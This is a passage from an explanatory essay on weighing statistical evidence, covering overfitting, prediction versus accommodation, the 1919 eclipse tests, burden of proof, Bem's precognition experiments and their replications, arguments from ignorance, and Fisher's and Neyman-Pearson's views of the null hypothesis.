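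This score gives forecasters a reason to report the probabilities they believe. Someone who thinks heads has a 0.7 probability expects an average score of −0.61 per toss by saying 0.7, −0.69 by saying 0.5 and −0.76 by saying 0.9. A forecaster who gives zero probability to a result that then happens gets a score of minus infinity.

If new data are not available, researchers can use cross-validation. They fit the hypothesis to most of the data they have, score it on the part they left out, and repeat this until they have left out every part once. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. Leaving out one head leaves five heads in nine tosses, so the fitted hypothesis gives the missing head a probability of 5/9. Leaving out one tail leaves six heads in nine, so the fitted hypothesis gives the missing tail a probability of 1/3.

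| | Fair coin | Coin with a fitted bias |
|---|---|---|
| **Scored on the tosses used to fit it** | −6.93 | −6.73 |
| **Scored by cross-validation** | −6.93 | −7.92 |

The fitted coin hypothesis predicts the ten tosses used to fit it better than its rival does, but it predicts new tosses worse. Its bias of 0.6 partly reflects luck in those ten tosses, which does not carry over to new ones. Statisticians call this overfitting.

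The Akaike information criterion corrects for overfitting without leaving out any data. It subtracts one from the logarithmic score for each fitted quantity. This lowers the fitted coin's score from −6.73 to −7.73, again below the fair coin's. In his chapter *Model Selection*, the philosopher John Norton explains that the danger of overfitting increases with the number of hypotheses a model allows. He thinks appeals to simplicity stand in for facts about the particular case, and he does not take the danger of overfitting as proof that nature tends to be simple.

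The Bayes factor is also a score for predictions. Suppose a forecaster starts out thinking that every bias is equally likely and learns from each toss. After h heads in n tosses, this forecaster gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). For any sequence of six heads and four tails, multiplying the forecaster's ten predictions gives 1/2,310, a logarithmic score of −7.75. A fair coin has a 1/1,024 probability of producing any given sequence of ten tosses. The ratio is 2.3 to 1 in favor of the fair coin, the same as the Bayes factor found above.

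### Predicting a result and fitting it afterwards

The likelihood ratio does not depend on when someone thought of a hypothesis. Yet people are usually more impressed by a theory that predicted a result than by one designed to fit it. Philosophers call designing a hypothesis to fit the data "accommodation".

Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, counts a result as predicted if the theory fits it without having been designed to, even if the result was already known. For example, Einstein's theory explained why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows, which astronomers had known for decades. Many people regard this as a prediction because Einstein apparently did not use the extra shift to construct his theory.

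Hardly anyone now thinks that data are worthless as evidence for a theory designed to fit them. Suppose a theory has predicted a hundred results, and its author then changes it to fit one more while keeping the rest. If only predictions counted, the improved theory would have no support, because its author designed it to fit all 101.

The more common view is that a successful prediction is a sign of something else that supports the theory. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation, or fitting a theory to data already known, is a faulty method only when scientists do not guard against overfitting. If a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, someone who then sets its probability of heads at 0.6 may be fitting the hypothesis to luck, whereas a hypothesis of 0.6 set before the tosses cannot have been overfitted to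 them. On this view, a reader who can check how a scientist fitted a theory, for example by cross-validation, has less reason to care when the scientist thought of it, but a reader who can't check may reasonably trust a prediction more.

Accommodation also has an advantage. A scientist who has already published a prediction may be tempted to invent or alter data to match it, while one who builds a theory around existing data has no such motive. Dellsén concludes that accommodation can be a sign that the data are genuine, and that science benefits from both successful prediction and accommodation.

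Predicting a result in advance is also different from rejecting a null hypothesis. In *Confirmationist and falsificationist paradigms of science*, the statistician Andrew Gelman contrasts two ways of working. A researcher can derive precise predictions from the hypothesis she favours and try to prove it wrong, or she can reject a null hypothesis that she never believed and present this as support for her own. In Gelman's example of the second approach, the favoured hypothesis is that the menstrual cycle affects how women dress, and the null is that the two are uncorrelated. Only the null has to be precise, so the researcher never directly tests her own, vaguer hypothesis.

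The eclipse expeditions tested Einstein's theory the way Gelman recommends. A measured deflection of 0.87 arcseconds would have counted heavily against general relativity, even though it would have rejected the null hypothesis that light does not bend.

Gelman thinks the indirect method is sometimes acceptable, because researchers may have to begin with a vague idea and rule out alternatives until they can make it precise. The philosopher Deborah Mayo replied that moving straight from a rejected null to a favoured theory is a fallacy, and that the founders of significance testing never allowed it. Gelman agreed that it is an error but said researchers commit it all the time. He added that Bayesian methods would not prevent it, because researchers could just as easily use them to declare a favoured theory confirmed.

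### Assumptions behind a prediction

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that an experiment always tests a theory together with the other assumptions used to make the prediction. If the prediction fails, at least one of them is wrong, but the failure does not show which. The blurred Sobral plates could therefore seem to support either Newton or Einstein, depending on what one assumed about the telescope's magnification.

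Einstein's theory also appeared to have failed a test in 1919. It implied that gravity should slightly redden the Sun's light, but the astronomer Charles St. John had looked for this effect without finding it. Dyson and colleagues wrote that the theory would need considerable changes if this result was final. Astronomers settled the question in the theory's favour only in the 1960s.

Scientists can often test an assumption separately, so Duhem's problem does not make every rescue of a theory equally good. On Príncipe, Eddington also photographed a different group of stars, far from the Sun, and compared the plates with ones F. A. Bellamy had taken of the same stars in Oxford. If his telescope had been distorting the images, those stars should also have appeared to shift, but he found no comparable shift.

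If the assumption can't be tested separately, it can be given its own probability. Suppose there was a 1% chance that an unnoticed fault made the 4-inch telescope equally likely to show any deflection from 0 to 3 arcseconds. Averaging over this possibility reduces the likelihood ratio for Einstein against Newton from 100 million to about 290. The lower ratio is still strong evidence, and it is more believable because few people could be 99.999999% sure that a telescope in a field in Brazil was working properly.

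### Hypotheses missing from the list

A likelihood ratio compares only the hypotheses it includes, and all of them may be false. If the 4-inch telescope had measured 2.6 arcseconds, the result would have favoured Einstein over Newton even more strongly than the actual measurement did. But 2.6 is nearly five standard deviations above Einstein's prediction, so the sensible conclusion would have been that both hypotheses were wrong or the telescope was faulty.

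Earman and Glymour made the related complaint that Eddington offered a false choice among three alternatives. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody answer that no serious theory at the time predicted any other value. Adding "something else" as a fourth hypothesis would not have helped much, because it predicts no particular value. Checking whether the winning hypothesis fits the data reasonably well by itself is more useful, and Gelman recommends this especially for models one likes. Einstein's hypothesis passes this check, since the result from the 4-inch telescope was only 1.3 standard deviations from his prediction.

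Rival hypotheses may predict the same thing. Newton's law and Einstein's theory both imply that the deflection is inversely proportional to a star's distance from the centre of the Sun. The Sobral photographs roughly confirmed this pattern, but its likelihood ratio between the two theories is 1, so the pattern favours neither. Other evidence can sometimes separate such rivals. For example, gas around the Sun could also bend starlight outward, but Dyson and colleagues calculated that the gas would have to be impossibly dense. No data can separate two theories that make the same predictions about everything observable.

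### Do we need prior probabilities?

Suppose a stranger shuffles a deck of cards, and you draw the seven of clubs. One hypothesis is that the deck is ordinary, and another is that all 52 cards are the seven of clubs. Your draw had a probability of 1/52 under the first hypothesis and 1 under the second. It therefore favours the trick deck by 52 to 1, but few people would now believe that the deck is a trick.

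Likelihoodists, who think that evidence can only favour one hypothesis over another, accept the figure of 52 to 1. They distinguish how strongly the card favours the trick deck from what you should believe. Lee and Pawitan are sympathetic to this approach. They present likelihood as a measure of support that is not a probability and so avoids the philosopher Karl Popper's objections to giving scientific theories probabilities.

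Bayesians reply that the likelihood ratio is puzzling only if one ignores the prior probabilities. Suppose that one deck in a hundred is a trick deck consisting of a single repeated card, which is equally likely to be any of the 52. Before the draw, the probability that the deck was all sevens of clubs was 1 in 5,200. Drawing a seven of clubs raises that probability to 1 in 100 and rules out the other 51 kinds of trick deck, so the overall chance of a trick deck is still 1%.

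The likelihoodists' strongest point is that the Bayes factor for a vague hypothesis depends on how the values it allows are weighted, and people can reasonably choose different weights. If "biased" means any probability of heads from 0 to 1, six heads in ten tosses favours the fair coin by 2.3 to 1. If it means any probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the ratio is about 1.04 to 1, and the tosses provide almost no evidence either way. Bayesians can answer that these are different hypotheses with different predictions, and that researchers should report the result for several of them. This is a good answer when the results all support the same conclusion, but when they don't, the data have not settled the question.

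Prior probabilities can also rule out a hypothesis by accident. In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow, assuming that every long-run frequency of sunrises from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After about 2.2 million sunrises, he got 0.9999995. But the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed out in 1918 that the same assumption gives a probability of zero to the claim that the sun will always rise. That claim requires a frequency of exactly 1, and any single frequency among infinitely many equally likely ones starts with a probability of zero. No number of sunrises can raise that probability, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

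Bayesians can avoid this by giving the exact value a positive probability, as the coin example did by treating "fair" as a separate hypothesis. The likelihood ratio does not determine how large that probability should be. A likelihoodist can tell a health service that the cold trial favours the remedy by 5.3 to 1. To decide whether to buy the remedy, the service also needs some idea of how probable it was, before the trial, that the remedy worked.

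## Extraordinary claims and missing evidence

Few people would give telepathy or alien visits as high a prior probability as the claim that a new cold remedy works. Critics of such claims usually express their doubt as a rule about who must prove what. According to the American science writer Michael Shermer, anyone who makes an extraordinary claim must prove that it has more validity than what almost everyone else believes. The astronomer Carl Sagan put it more briefly: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Steven Novella, the neurologist who founded Science-Based Medicine, goes further, writing that science assumes any new hypothesis is wrong until the evidence for it reaches a sufficient standard.

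The usual illustration comes from the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who imagined a china teapot orbiting the Sun, too small for any telescope to find. Nobody can prove that the teapot isn't there, but that is no reason to believe in it. It seems to follow that the burden of proof always falls on the person who makes the positive claim that something exists or works.

### Why the burden does not follow the positive claim

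The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, reject this conclusion, although they agree with the critics about aliens and telepathy. Their first reason is that anyone can restate a positive claim as a negative one. In logical notation,

∃x A(x) is equivalent to ¬∀x ¬A(x)

"Something is A" means the same as "it is false that everything is not A." Someone who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun can therefore say, "I only deny that everything orbiting the Sun is something other than a teapot." The doubter is then making a claim about every object in orbit. If the burden of proof followed the positive claim, rewording the claim would move the burden from the believer to the doubter.

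The burden of proof does not always fall on the person who claims that something existed, however the claim is worded. Some people who deny such a claim plainly have the burden. For example, historians make a positive claim when they say that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in their camps, but the evidence is so strong that the few people who deny it have to account for that evidence.

The psychologist Terence Hines defends the rule because it is often impossible to disprove even a ridiculous claim, such as that Santa Claus exists. One specimen would prove that a thing exists, but disproving it may require searching everywhere. This is a good practical reason to ask believers for their evidence first, but it does not make their claims improbable. For example, nobody has shown that some birch tree in Siberia has exactly 20,000 leaves, and nobody could disprove it, but with so many birches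 it is almost certainly true.

Negative claims are not always hard to prove. Pigliucci and Boudry point out that they could easily prove they do not have a million dollars in their pockets. In *Epistemological Peeves*, Weissman notes that mathematicians can prove there is no largest prime number.

### Prior probabilities and unequal costs

Pigliucci and Boudry replace the rule with two kinds of burden. An evidential burden falls on whoever defends the less probable claim, given what people already know. A prudential burden arises when one mistake would cost more than the other, as with a smoke alarm, where a missed fire is much worse than a false alarm. (At one point the paper calls type I errors false negatives. They are false positives, and its examples use the terms correctly.)

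A reason not to act on a claim is easy to mistake for evidence that the claim is false. A blog post published by the BMJ argues that doctors usually consider any therapy ineffective until someone shows sound evidence to the contrary, and that they do so in the interest of their patients. The patients' interest is a reason not to prescribe an unproved therapy, but it doesn't show that the therapy is probably useless.

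Wrongly believing in Russell's teapot would do about as little harm as wrongly denying it, so the burden of proof depends only on the evidence. The teapot has a low prior probability because teapots are made on Earth, and someone would have had to launch one into space.

A claim also becomes less probable as it requires more assumptions. If a spaceship made a crop circle, then aliens exist, they have reached Earth, and they flattened the wheat. If each of these had a 1 in 10 chance given the ones before it, all three together would have a 1 in 1,000 chance. Pigliucci and Boudry use this to explain Occam's razor, the principle that one should not assume more than the evidence requires.

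Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000, and a study's result is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The odds rise from 1:9,999 to 20:9,999, a probability of about 0.2%.

Several studies together can provide extraordinary evidence. Three more independent studies, each favouring the claim by 20 to 1, would raise its probability from 0.2% to 94%. But the studies must be independent, because four studies with the same flaw may provide little more evidence than one.

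### Bem's experiments on precognition

A leading psychology journal published evidence in 2011 that people can sense the future. *Feeling the Future* (Bem, 2011) reported nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, and eight of the experiments gave statistically significant results. The average effect size was 0.22, meaning that scores differed from chance by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which psychologists regard as a small effect.

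In Experiment 1, 100 students at Cornell University saw two curtains on a computer screen and guessed which one hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the student had guessed. When the picture was erotic, the students chose the right curtain 53.1% of the time, about 48 more correct guesses out of 1,560 than the 50% expected by luck. With other pictures, they were right 49.8% of the time.

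Bem accepted that without a theory of how precognition works, it was fair to demand extraordinary evidence, but he did not think it fair to reject all such evidence in advance.

Wagenmakers, Wetzels and colleagues (2011), in *Why Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*, replied that the evidence was not even strong. They argued that Bem had partly explored his data. Experiment 1 also included neutral, negative, positive and romantic pictures, and if only the negative ones had given an unusual result, Bem might have proposed a different explanation to fit it. Bem and his co-authors later answered that four of the nine experiments were replications of others in the set.

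Wagenmakers and colleagues calculated Bayes factors for ten of Bem's tests. One test gave what they call "substantial" evidence for precognition, meaning a ratio between 3 and 10 to 1. Three gave substantial evidence against it, and the other six gave ratios below 3 to 1 in either direction. Experiment 1 had a p-value of 0.01, but its Bayes factor was only about 1.6 to 1 in favour of precognition.

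Bem, Utts and Johnson, in *Must Psychologists Change the Way They Analyze Their Data?*, objected that their critics' Bayes factors allowed for absurdly large effects. They repeated the analysis assuming a 90% probability that the effect, if real, was no larger than 0.5.

| | Wagenmakers and colleagues' assumption | Bem and colleagues' assumption |
|---|---|---|
| **Probability of an effect of 0.8 or more, if precognition exists** | 57% | About 1% |
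| **All nine experiments combined** | 1.6 to 1 against precognition | 13,669 to 1 for precognition |
| **Probability of precognition for someone who started at 1 in 10,000** | 0.006% | 58% |

As with the coin of unknown bias, the result depends on how large an effect the rival hypothesis allows. Bem and colleagues seem to be right on this point, although Wagenmakers and colleagues maintained that their arguments still held, according to Bayesian Spectacles' *Yes, Psychologists Must Change the Way They Analyze Their Data*. One of Wagenmakers and colleagues' own arguments supports Bem and colleagues. They calculated that a gambler who could foresee the colour at roulette 53.1% of the time, starting with 100 euros and betting 10 at a time, would have a 48.6% chance of reaching a million. Since casinos make a profit, any real precognition must be very weak, so it makes little sense to expect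 large effects.

The figure of 13,669 to 1, like the ratio of 100 million to 1 from the 1919 eclipse, leaves out the chance of an unnoticed fault. If loose analysis or some other fault had a 1% chance of producing results like Bem's without any precognition, the results cannot favour precognition by more than 100 to 1. Someone who initially gave precognition a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real would then give it no more than about a 1% chance.

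The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1748 that testimony can establish a miracle only if it would be even more miraculous for the testimony to be false. The psychologist Daryl Bem used simple statistics in his precognition studies because readers who think precognition very improbable may reasonably suspect a hidden flaw in a complicated analysis.

Wagenmakers and colleagues gave precognition an illustrative prior probability of 10⁻²⁰ and calculated that an experiment with about 2,000 participants could overcome even that. If the effect were as large as in Experiment 1, the Bayes factor would be about 10²⁴. They added that the experiment would have to follow a fixed plan and be done with the utmost care. But the chance of a fault in the experiment would limit the Bayes factor too, however many people took part.

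### Attempts to repeat the experiments

A new team following a fixed plan can rule out some of those faults. *Failing the Future* (Ritchie, Wiseman and French, 2012) repeated Bem's Experiment 9, which had the largest effect of the nine, 0.42. Bem had said it should be among the easiest to replicate. Participants saw 48 words and typed as many as they could remember. The computer then chose 24 at random for them to practise. In Bem's experiment, people had remembered more of the words they were about to practise than of the others.

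Ritchie and colleagues registered their plans in advance and used Bem's software to test 50 people at each of three British universities. They also corrected a flaw in the original experiment, in which the person who fixed misspelt answers could see which words the participant had practised, though Bem said that the spelling corrections made little difference. None of the three replications found a significant effect, and the combined p-value was 0.83. Together, the replications had 99.92% power to detect an effect as large as Bem's.

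Bem and others later combined 90 experiments in a meta-analysis also called *Feeling the Future*, and found a small but highly significant average effect of 0.09. The effect was 0.11 in experiments that required quick responses and a nonsignificant 0.03 in slower ones. The paper describes the word-recall procedure as quite different from the quick ones. That difference could explain why Ritchie and colleagues found nothing, but accepting this explanation also means giving up the experiment that had produced Bem's largest effect as evidence.

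Researchers have now repeated Bem's Experiment 1, which required quick responses, on a much larger scale. Kekecs, Palfi and colleagues (2023) designed their replication, reported in *Raising the value of research studies in psychological science*, with a panel of 15 people who favoured a psychic interpretation of Bem's results and 14 who opposed it. Walleczek, von Stillfried and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure in three online studies, reported in *Metascientific replication project with the advanced meta-experimental protocol*.

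| | Guesses about erotic pictures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| **Bem** | 1,560 | 53.1% |
| **Kekecs and colleagues** | 37,836 | 49.89% |
| **Walleczek and colleagues, study 1** | 37,836 | 49.48% |
| **Study 2** | 127,000 | 49.65% |
| **Study 3** | 217,800 | 50.07% |

None of the four replications found Bem's effect. When Walleczek and colleagues reexamined the data from their first study, they noticed that participants had done slightly worse than chance. They ran the second study to test this and got the same result (p = 0.013), but the third and largest study did not reproduce it.

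A hypothesis that allows scores above chance, below chance and exactly at chance gains little support from any of them. For example, a believer could say that the participants in the second study used precognition to avoid the pictures. Some parapsychologists also suggest that the experimenter's own psychic powers can interfere with the results.

### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

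A replication that finds nothing is a search that came up empty. People often dismiss such results by saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. Whether they are right depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Let p be the prior probability that a thing exists and s the probability that the search would find it if it does. If the search never gives a false alarm, then after it finds nothing,

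P(it exists) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

Suppose a claim has a 50% probability of being true. If a search would find evidence 90% of the time when the claim is true, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If the search would find evidence only 5% of the time, finding nothing lowers it to about 49%. If nobody has searched, or the search could not have found evidence, the probability stays at 50%.

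Weissman's example is crossing a road. If you look both ways and see no cars, you have good evidence that none are coming. If you look at your feet and then at the sky, you also see no cars, but you have learned almost nothing about whether any are coming.

The three replications by Ritchie and colleagues had only a 0.08% chance of missing an effect of 0.42, and a 95% chance of giving a nonsignificant result if there was no effect. Their nonsignificant result therefore favors no effect over an effect of 0.42 by about 1,200 to 1. But Bem's similar Experiment 8 had found an effect of only 0.19, which the replications had about a 25% chance of missing. Their result favors no effect over an effect of that size by only about 4 to 1.

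The results of the third study by Walleczek and colleagues favour a true rate of 50% over 50.5% by more than 2,000 to 1, but they can hardly distinguish 50% from 50.05%. Missing evidence can make a strong effect very unlikely without ruling out one too weak to detect.

Russell's teapot is the extreme case because astronomers could not have found it. Their failure to find it is therefore no evidence against it, and all the doubt about it comes from its low prior probability.

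Creationists sometimes cite gaps in the fossil record as evidence against evolution. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that fossils form only in rare conditions, so we should expect many gaps even if evolution is true. By contrast, they would expect medical science to have detected qi, the energy that acupuncturists say flows through the body, if it existed. They would also expect a spacecraft that landed on Earth to leave physical traces, or at least to appear in some good photographs.

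A believer can explain the lack of photographs by saying governments are hiding them. This makes the missing evidence less surprising, but it lowers the claim's prior probability by adding a large conspiracy. The explanation helps only if the conspiracy is more probable than the evidence going missing without one.

Investigators fail to identify a small share of UFO sightings, at most about 10%. These cases would be strong evidence for aliens only if investigators could normally explain every sighting that aliens didn't cause. But investigators have limited time, and witnesses often give them little information, so some cases would remain unexplained even if no alien had ever visited Earth.

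### Arguments from ignorance

Textbooks on reasoning list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. The standard example is the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. Yet people reasonably argue that a drug is safe because nobody has found any side effects. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, suggest that both are legitimate kinds of argument, and that the textbook examples are weak ones.

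Suppose a test flags 70% of toxic drugs and 5% of safe ones. If half of all new drugs are toxic, a flagged drug has a 93% chance of being toxic and an unflagged one has a 76% chance of being safe, so the positive finding is more convincing than the negative one. If only a tenth of new drugs are toxic, those chances are 61% and 97%, and the argument from missing evidence, that an unflagged drug is safe, is stronger.

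In an experiment with two topics, Oaksford and Hahn found that people were more convinced by 50 negative tests than by one. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (2005), Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir tried four other topics. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to read short dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another, for example that privatising public transport is or is not beneficial. The readers rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

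| What Hahn and colleagues varied | Average ratings |
|---|---|
| **More or less reliable source** | 5.58 and 3.21 |
| **Positive or negative argument** | 4.53 and 4.27 |
| **Listener already "fairly convinced", or only "sort of believed" it** | 4.47 and 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction a Bayesian would expect. But almost any theory of argument predicts that a reliable source is more convincing, and the other two differences were small. The experiment shows that people consider the right factors, but not that they weigh them as Bayes' rule requires.

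The ghost argument also concludes that something exists because nobody has disproved it. Even this kind of reasoning can be reasonable. Suppose you ask whether your colleague Smith is coming to a picnic, and the organiser answers that Smith hasn't said he isn't. You can conclude very little if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, you can conclude that he is coming.

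Hahn and colleagues tested arguments from missing evidence with 72 students, using a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Arguments that drew a positive conclusion from a lack of evidence against it were rated 3.36 out of 10 on average. In the library example they averaged 6.16, compared with 4.0 for the more familiar argument that something is absent because no record mentions it. People seem to judge such arguments partly by how complete they expect the records to be.

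Some philosophers say it is a fallacy to argue that ghosts exist because no one has disproved them, since this illegitimately shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the argument as weak without explaining why, and that a lack of disproof can be a good reason to believe something. They argue that it is a bad reason to believe in ghosts because no available test would be good at detecting them and they were improbable to begin with.

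The same explanation applies to Senator Joseph McCarthy's argument that a man was a communist because "there is nothing in the files to disprove" it. The files would contain no such disproof for most people, communist or not. *The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) applies a similar analysis to circular and slippery-slope arguments.

### Does expert opinion bring the default back?

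This depends on prior probabilities, which people can disagree about. A ufologist might say that thousands of reported sightings have made alien visits probable, so the burden now falls on the doubters. To prevent this, Pigliucci and Boudry would take prior probabilities from the consensus of the relevant experts. Ufologists could answer that they are the experts on UFOs. Pigliucci and Boudry reply that the relevant experts are the ones the scientific community already recognises, and that ufologists have not convinced that community.

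This looks very much like the old rule under another name. A new claim starts with a low probability because established scientists doubt it, and its supporters' views don't count until they have persuaded those scientists. Gastroenterologists polled in 1983 would probably have given a low prior probability to the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. The prior can also depend on which experts one asks. In a survey of 1,100 American professors that Bem cites, 34% of the psychologists called psychic phenomena impossible, compared with 2% of everyone else. Taken literally, "impossible" means a prior probability of zero.

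Enough evidence can outweigh any prior probability above zero, and the amount needed can be calculated. To reach 95%, someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 needs evidence that is about 190,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone who starts at 1 in 100 needs a ratio of about 1,900 to 1. After evidence with a ratio of a million to one, they would be at 99.0% and 99.99%, so their original disagreement would hardly matter. A rule that a claim is wrong until the evidence is "sufficient" does not specify how much is sufficient, so a determined sceptic can keep raising the standard.

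Weaker evidence can also make a claim more probable. Novella suggests rejecting the null hypothesis only when the data would be extremely improbable if it were true. The cold trial doesn't meet that standard, but it still raises the probability that the remedy works, perhaps by enough to justify a larger trial.

But this reply works only if people can agree on how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis. Pigliucci and Boudry think there may now be enough evidence of acupuncture's limited benefits for sceptics to reconsider rejecting it outright, although both still reject the theory of qi. Novella thinks acupuncture has not been clearly shown to work better than placebo for any use. All three doubt the theory, so they disagree mainly about how to read the trials.

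Bem and Wagenmakers disagreed about the strength of the evidence for precognition even when they analysed the same nine experiments. Kekecs and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by having believers and sceptics approve the procedure before anyone collected the data. The 29 panel members had to agree only on what would be a fair test of precognition, even if they disagreed about how probable it was.

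## What the null hypothesis does in a statistical test

Believers and sceptics could agree on a test of precognition partly because the null hypothesis made a definite prediction. If nobody can sense the future, people will pick the right one of two curtains half the time. Both sides can calculate this without accepting the hypothesis.

### Eight cups of tea

R. A. Fisher gave the null hypothesis its name in 1935, in *The Design of Experiments*. His first example, which also appears in an anthology as *Mathematics of a Lady Tasting Tea* (1956), concerns a lady who says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first. The experimenter makes eight cups, four of each kind, and serves them in random order. The lady knows there are four of each and must pick out the four with the milk poured first.

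She can choose her first cup in 8 ways, her second in 7, her third in 6 and her fourth in 5, which makes 1,680 sequences. Each set of four cups appears in 24 different orders among these sequences, so there are 1,680/24 = 70 different sets. If she cannot taste any difference, each set is equally likely to be the right one.

| Milk-first cups among her four | Number of sets | Probability if she cannot tell |
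|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.4% |
| 3 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 2 | 36 | 51.4% |
| 1 | 16 | 22.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 1.4% |

If she finds all four, the p-value is 1/70, and Fisher would accept her claim. Three out of four would not be enough, because someone guessing would do at least that well 17 times in 70, or 24% of the time. With only six cups, even a perfect score would have a p-value of 1/20. With twelve, she could confuse one cup of each kind and still have a p-value of 37/924, or 4%.

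The calculation depends on serving the cups in random order. If the experimenter put sugar in every cup that had the milk first, the lady could sort the cups by sweetness. She would get them either all right or all wrong, so her chance of a perfect score would be one half. Fisher pointed out that nobody can make eight cups alike in every other respect, since the china varies and the tea cools. The random order prevents these differences from systematically helping her.

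Fisher did not think one significant result was enough to demonstrate a phenomenon, because a one-in-a-million event will sometimes happen, and it may happen in our experiment. He said we can demonstrate a phenomenon when we know how to conduct an experiment that will rarely fail to give a significant result.

The hypothesis that the lady can taste the difference cannot be the null hypothesis, because it does not specify how often she will be right. One could make it exact by claiming she is never wrong, but then a single mistake would disprove it.

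### Neyman and Pearson's rules of behaviour

Getting every cup wrong has the same 1 in 70 chance as getting every cup right. It makes sense to count only the perfect score in the lady's favour, but that is because of what she says she can do, not because of the null hypothesis. The psychologist William Rozeboom gave a more extreme example in *The Fallacy of the Null-Hypothesis Significance Test* (1960). A researcher could keep a type I error rate of 5% by rejecting the null hypothesis whenever the result fell in a narrow band in the middle of the expected range. This would be absurd, but only because such results are even less likely if there is a real effect.

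The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson made the alternative hypothesis part of the test. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they doubted that any test based on probability could by itself provide valuable evidence about whether a particular hypothesis is true. They looked instead for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would keep people from being wrong too often in the long run.

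Suppose researchers planning a larger trial of the cold remedy set the type I error rate at no more than 5%. They then choose an effect they would not want to miss, such as the treated patient recovering first in 70% of pairs, and aim for 80% power to detect it. The ten-pair trial had only about 15% power to detect that effect. With 37 pairs, they could reject the null hypothesis when the treated patient recovers first in 24 or more. They would then reject it 4.9% of the time if the remedy is useless and 81% of the time if it has the chosen effect.

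Neyman and Pearson also worked out which results should lead to rejection. When both hypotheses give an exact probability for every possible result, the most powerful test with a given type I error rate rejects the null hypothesis if the likelihood ratio against it is high enough. In the cold trial, the ratio rises with every pair in which the treated patient recovers first, so the best test rejects the null hypothesis when the number of such pairs reaches a set minimum.

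Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two errors to the investigator. They compared this choice to a problem Laplace had considered, of how many judges in a court should have to vote for a conviction. The answer depends on whether convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, which depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine, how dangerous released criminals are, and what people currently think about punishment. They used the courtroom to explain why the consequences of errors matter, not to argue that scientists should presume the null hypothesis to be true.

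### What "not rejected" means

If the treated patient recovers first in 23 of the 37 pairs, the result falls just short of statistical significance. Fisher would have said that the experiment had failed to disprove the null hypothesis, which is "never proved or established". Bayesian Spectacles' *This Statement by Sir Ronald Fisher Will Shock You* quotes a complaint by Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist who pioneered Bayesian tests, that Fisher's null hypothesis was only "set up like a coconut to stand until it is hit". A test that can only disprove hypotheses cannot measure the support for a scientific law when that law is the null hypothesis.

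When researchers accept the null hypothesis under Neyman and Pearson's rule, they are deciding what to do. Neyman and Pearson sometimes used the weaker phrase "accepting it or remaining in doubt". Five years earlier, in *On the Use and Interpretation of Certain Test Criteria* (1928), they had written that tests "give no final verdict" but help the user reach a decision.

A test can lead to accepting the null hypothesis even when the evidence favours the alternative. For example, a result of 23 pairs out of 37 is 1.8 times as probable if the remedy has the stated effect as if it does nothing, but it is not strong enough to reject the null hypothesis.

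Gao (2020), in *P-values*, gives an example in which the evidence favours neither side. An old painkiller lasts 24 hours on average. The null hypothesis is that a new one lasts just as long, and the alternative is that it lasts 28 hours. Fifty patients report an average of 26 hours, which is halfway between the two and so equally probable under both hypotheses. But it is only one standard error (the standard deviation of the average) from 24, so the investigator accepts the null hypothesis. Gao mentions the conventional power of 80%, but this test has a power of only about 52% and would need about 98 patients to reach 80%.

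Rozeboom argued that type II errors can exist only if failing to reject the null hypothesis is a reason to accept it. This seems too strict, because a health service that misses a useful remedy has lost something whether the researchers believed the remedy was useless or just remained in doubt.

Fisher disliked treating tests as decisions. In later editions of his book, he blamed much confusion on attempts to fit significance tests into a different framework from the one he and others had developed them for. In 1955 he wrote that phrases such as "inductive behaviour" had often misled mathematicians "without personal contact with the Natural Sciences".

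Researchers now commonly combine Fisher's method with Neyman and Pearson's. Other writers first combined the two around 1940, according to *The null hypothesis significance test and the dichotomization of the p-value* (Mezones-Holguín, Al-kassab-Córdova and colleagues, 2024). In a typical medical trial, researchers set an error rate and a power in advance, as Neyman and Pearson recommended, and then report a p-value, as Fisher did. Readers can easily mistake the p-value for an error rate, or for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

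Westover, Westover and Bianchi (2011), in *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning*, asked 246 American doctors what a study has shown if it tests a drug and gets a p-value below 0.05. The options included that the null hypothesis is false, that it is probably false, and that the alternative is probably true. The right answer was "none of the above", which made up only 12 of the 190 tabulated answers.

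### A hypothesis nobody has to believe

Under either method, the null hypothesis has to be specific enough for researchers to calculate how the data would be distributed if it were true. They can use that distribution to limit how often they report noise as a finding. They can do both without believing the null hypothesis.

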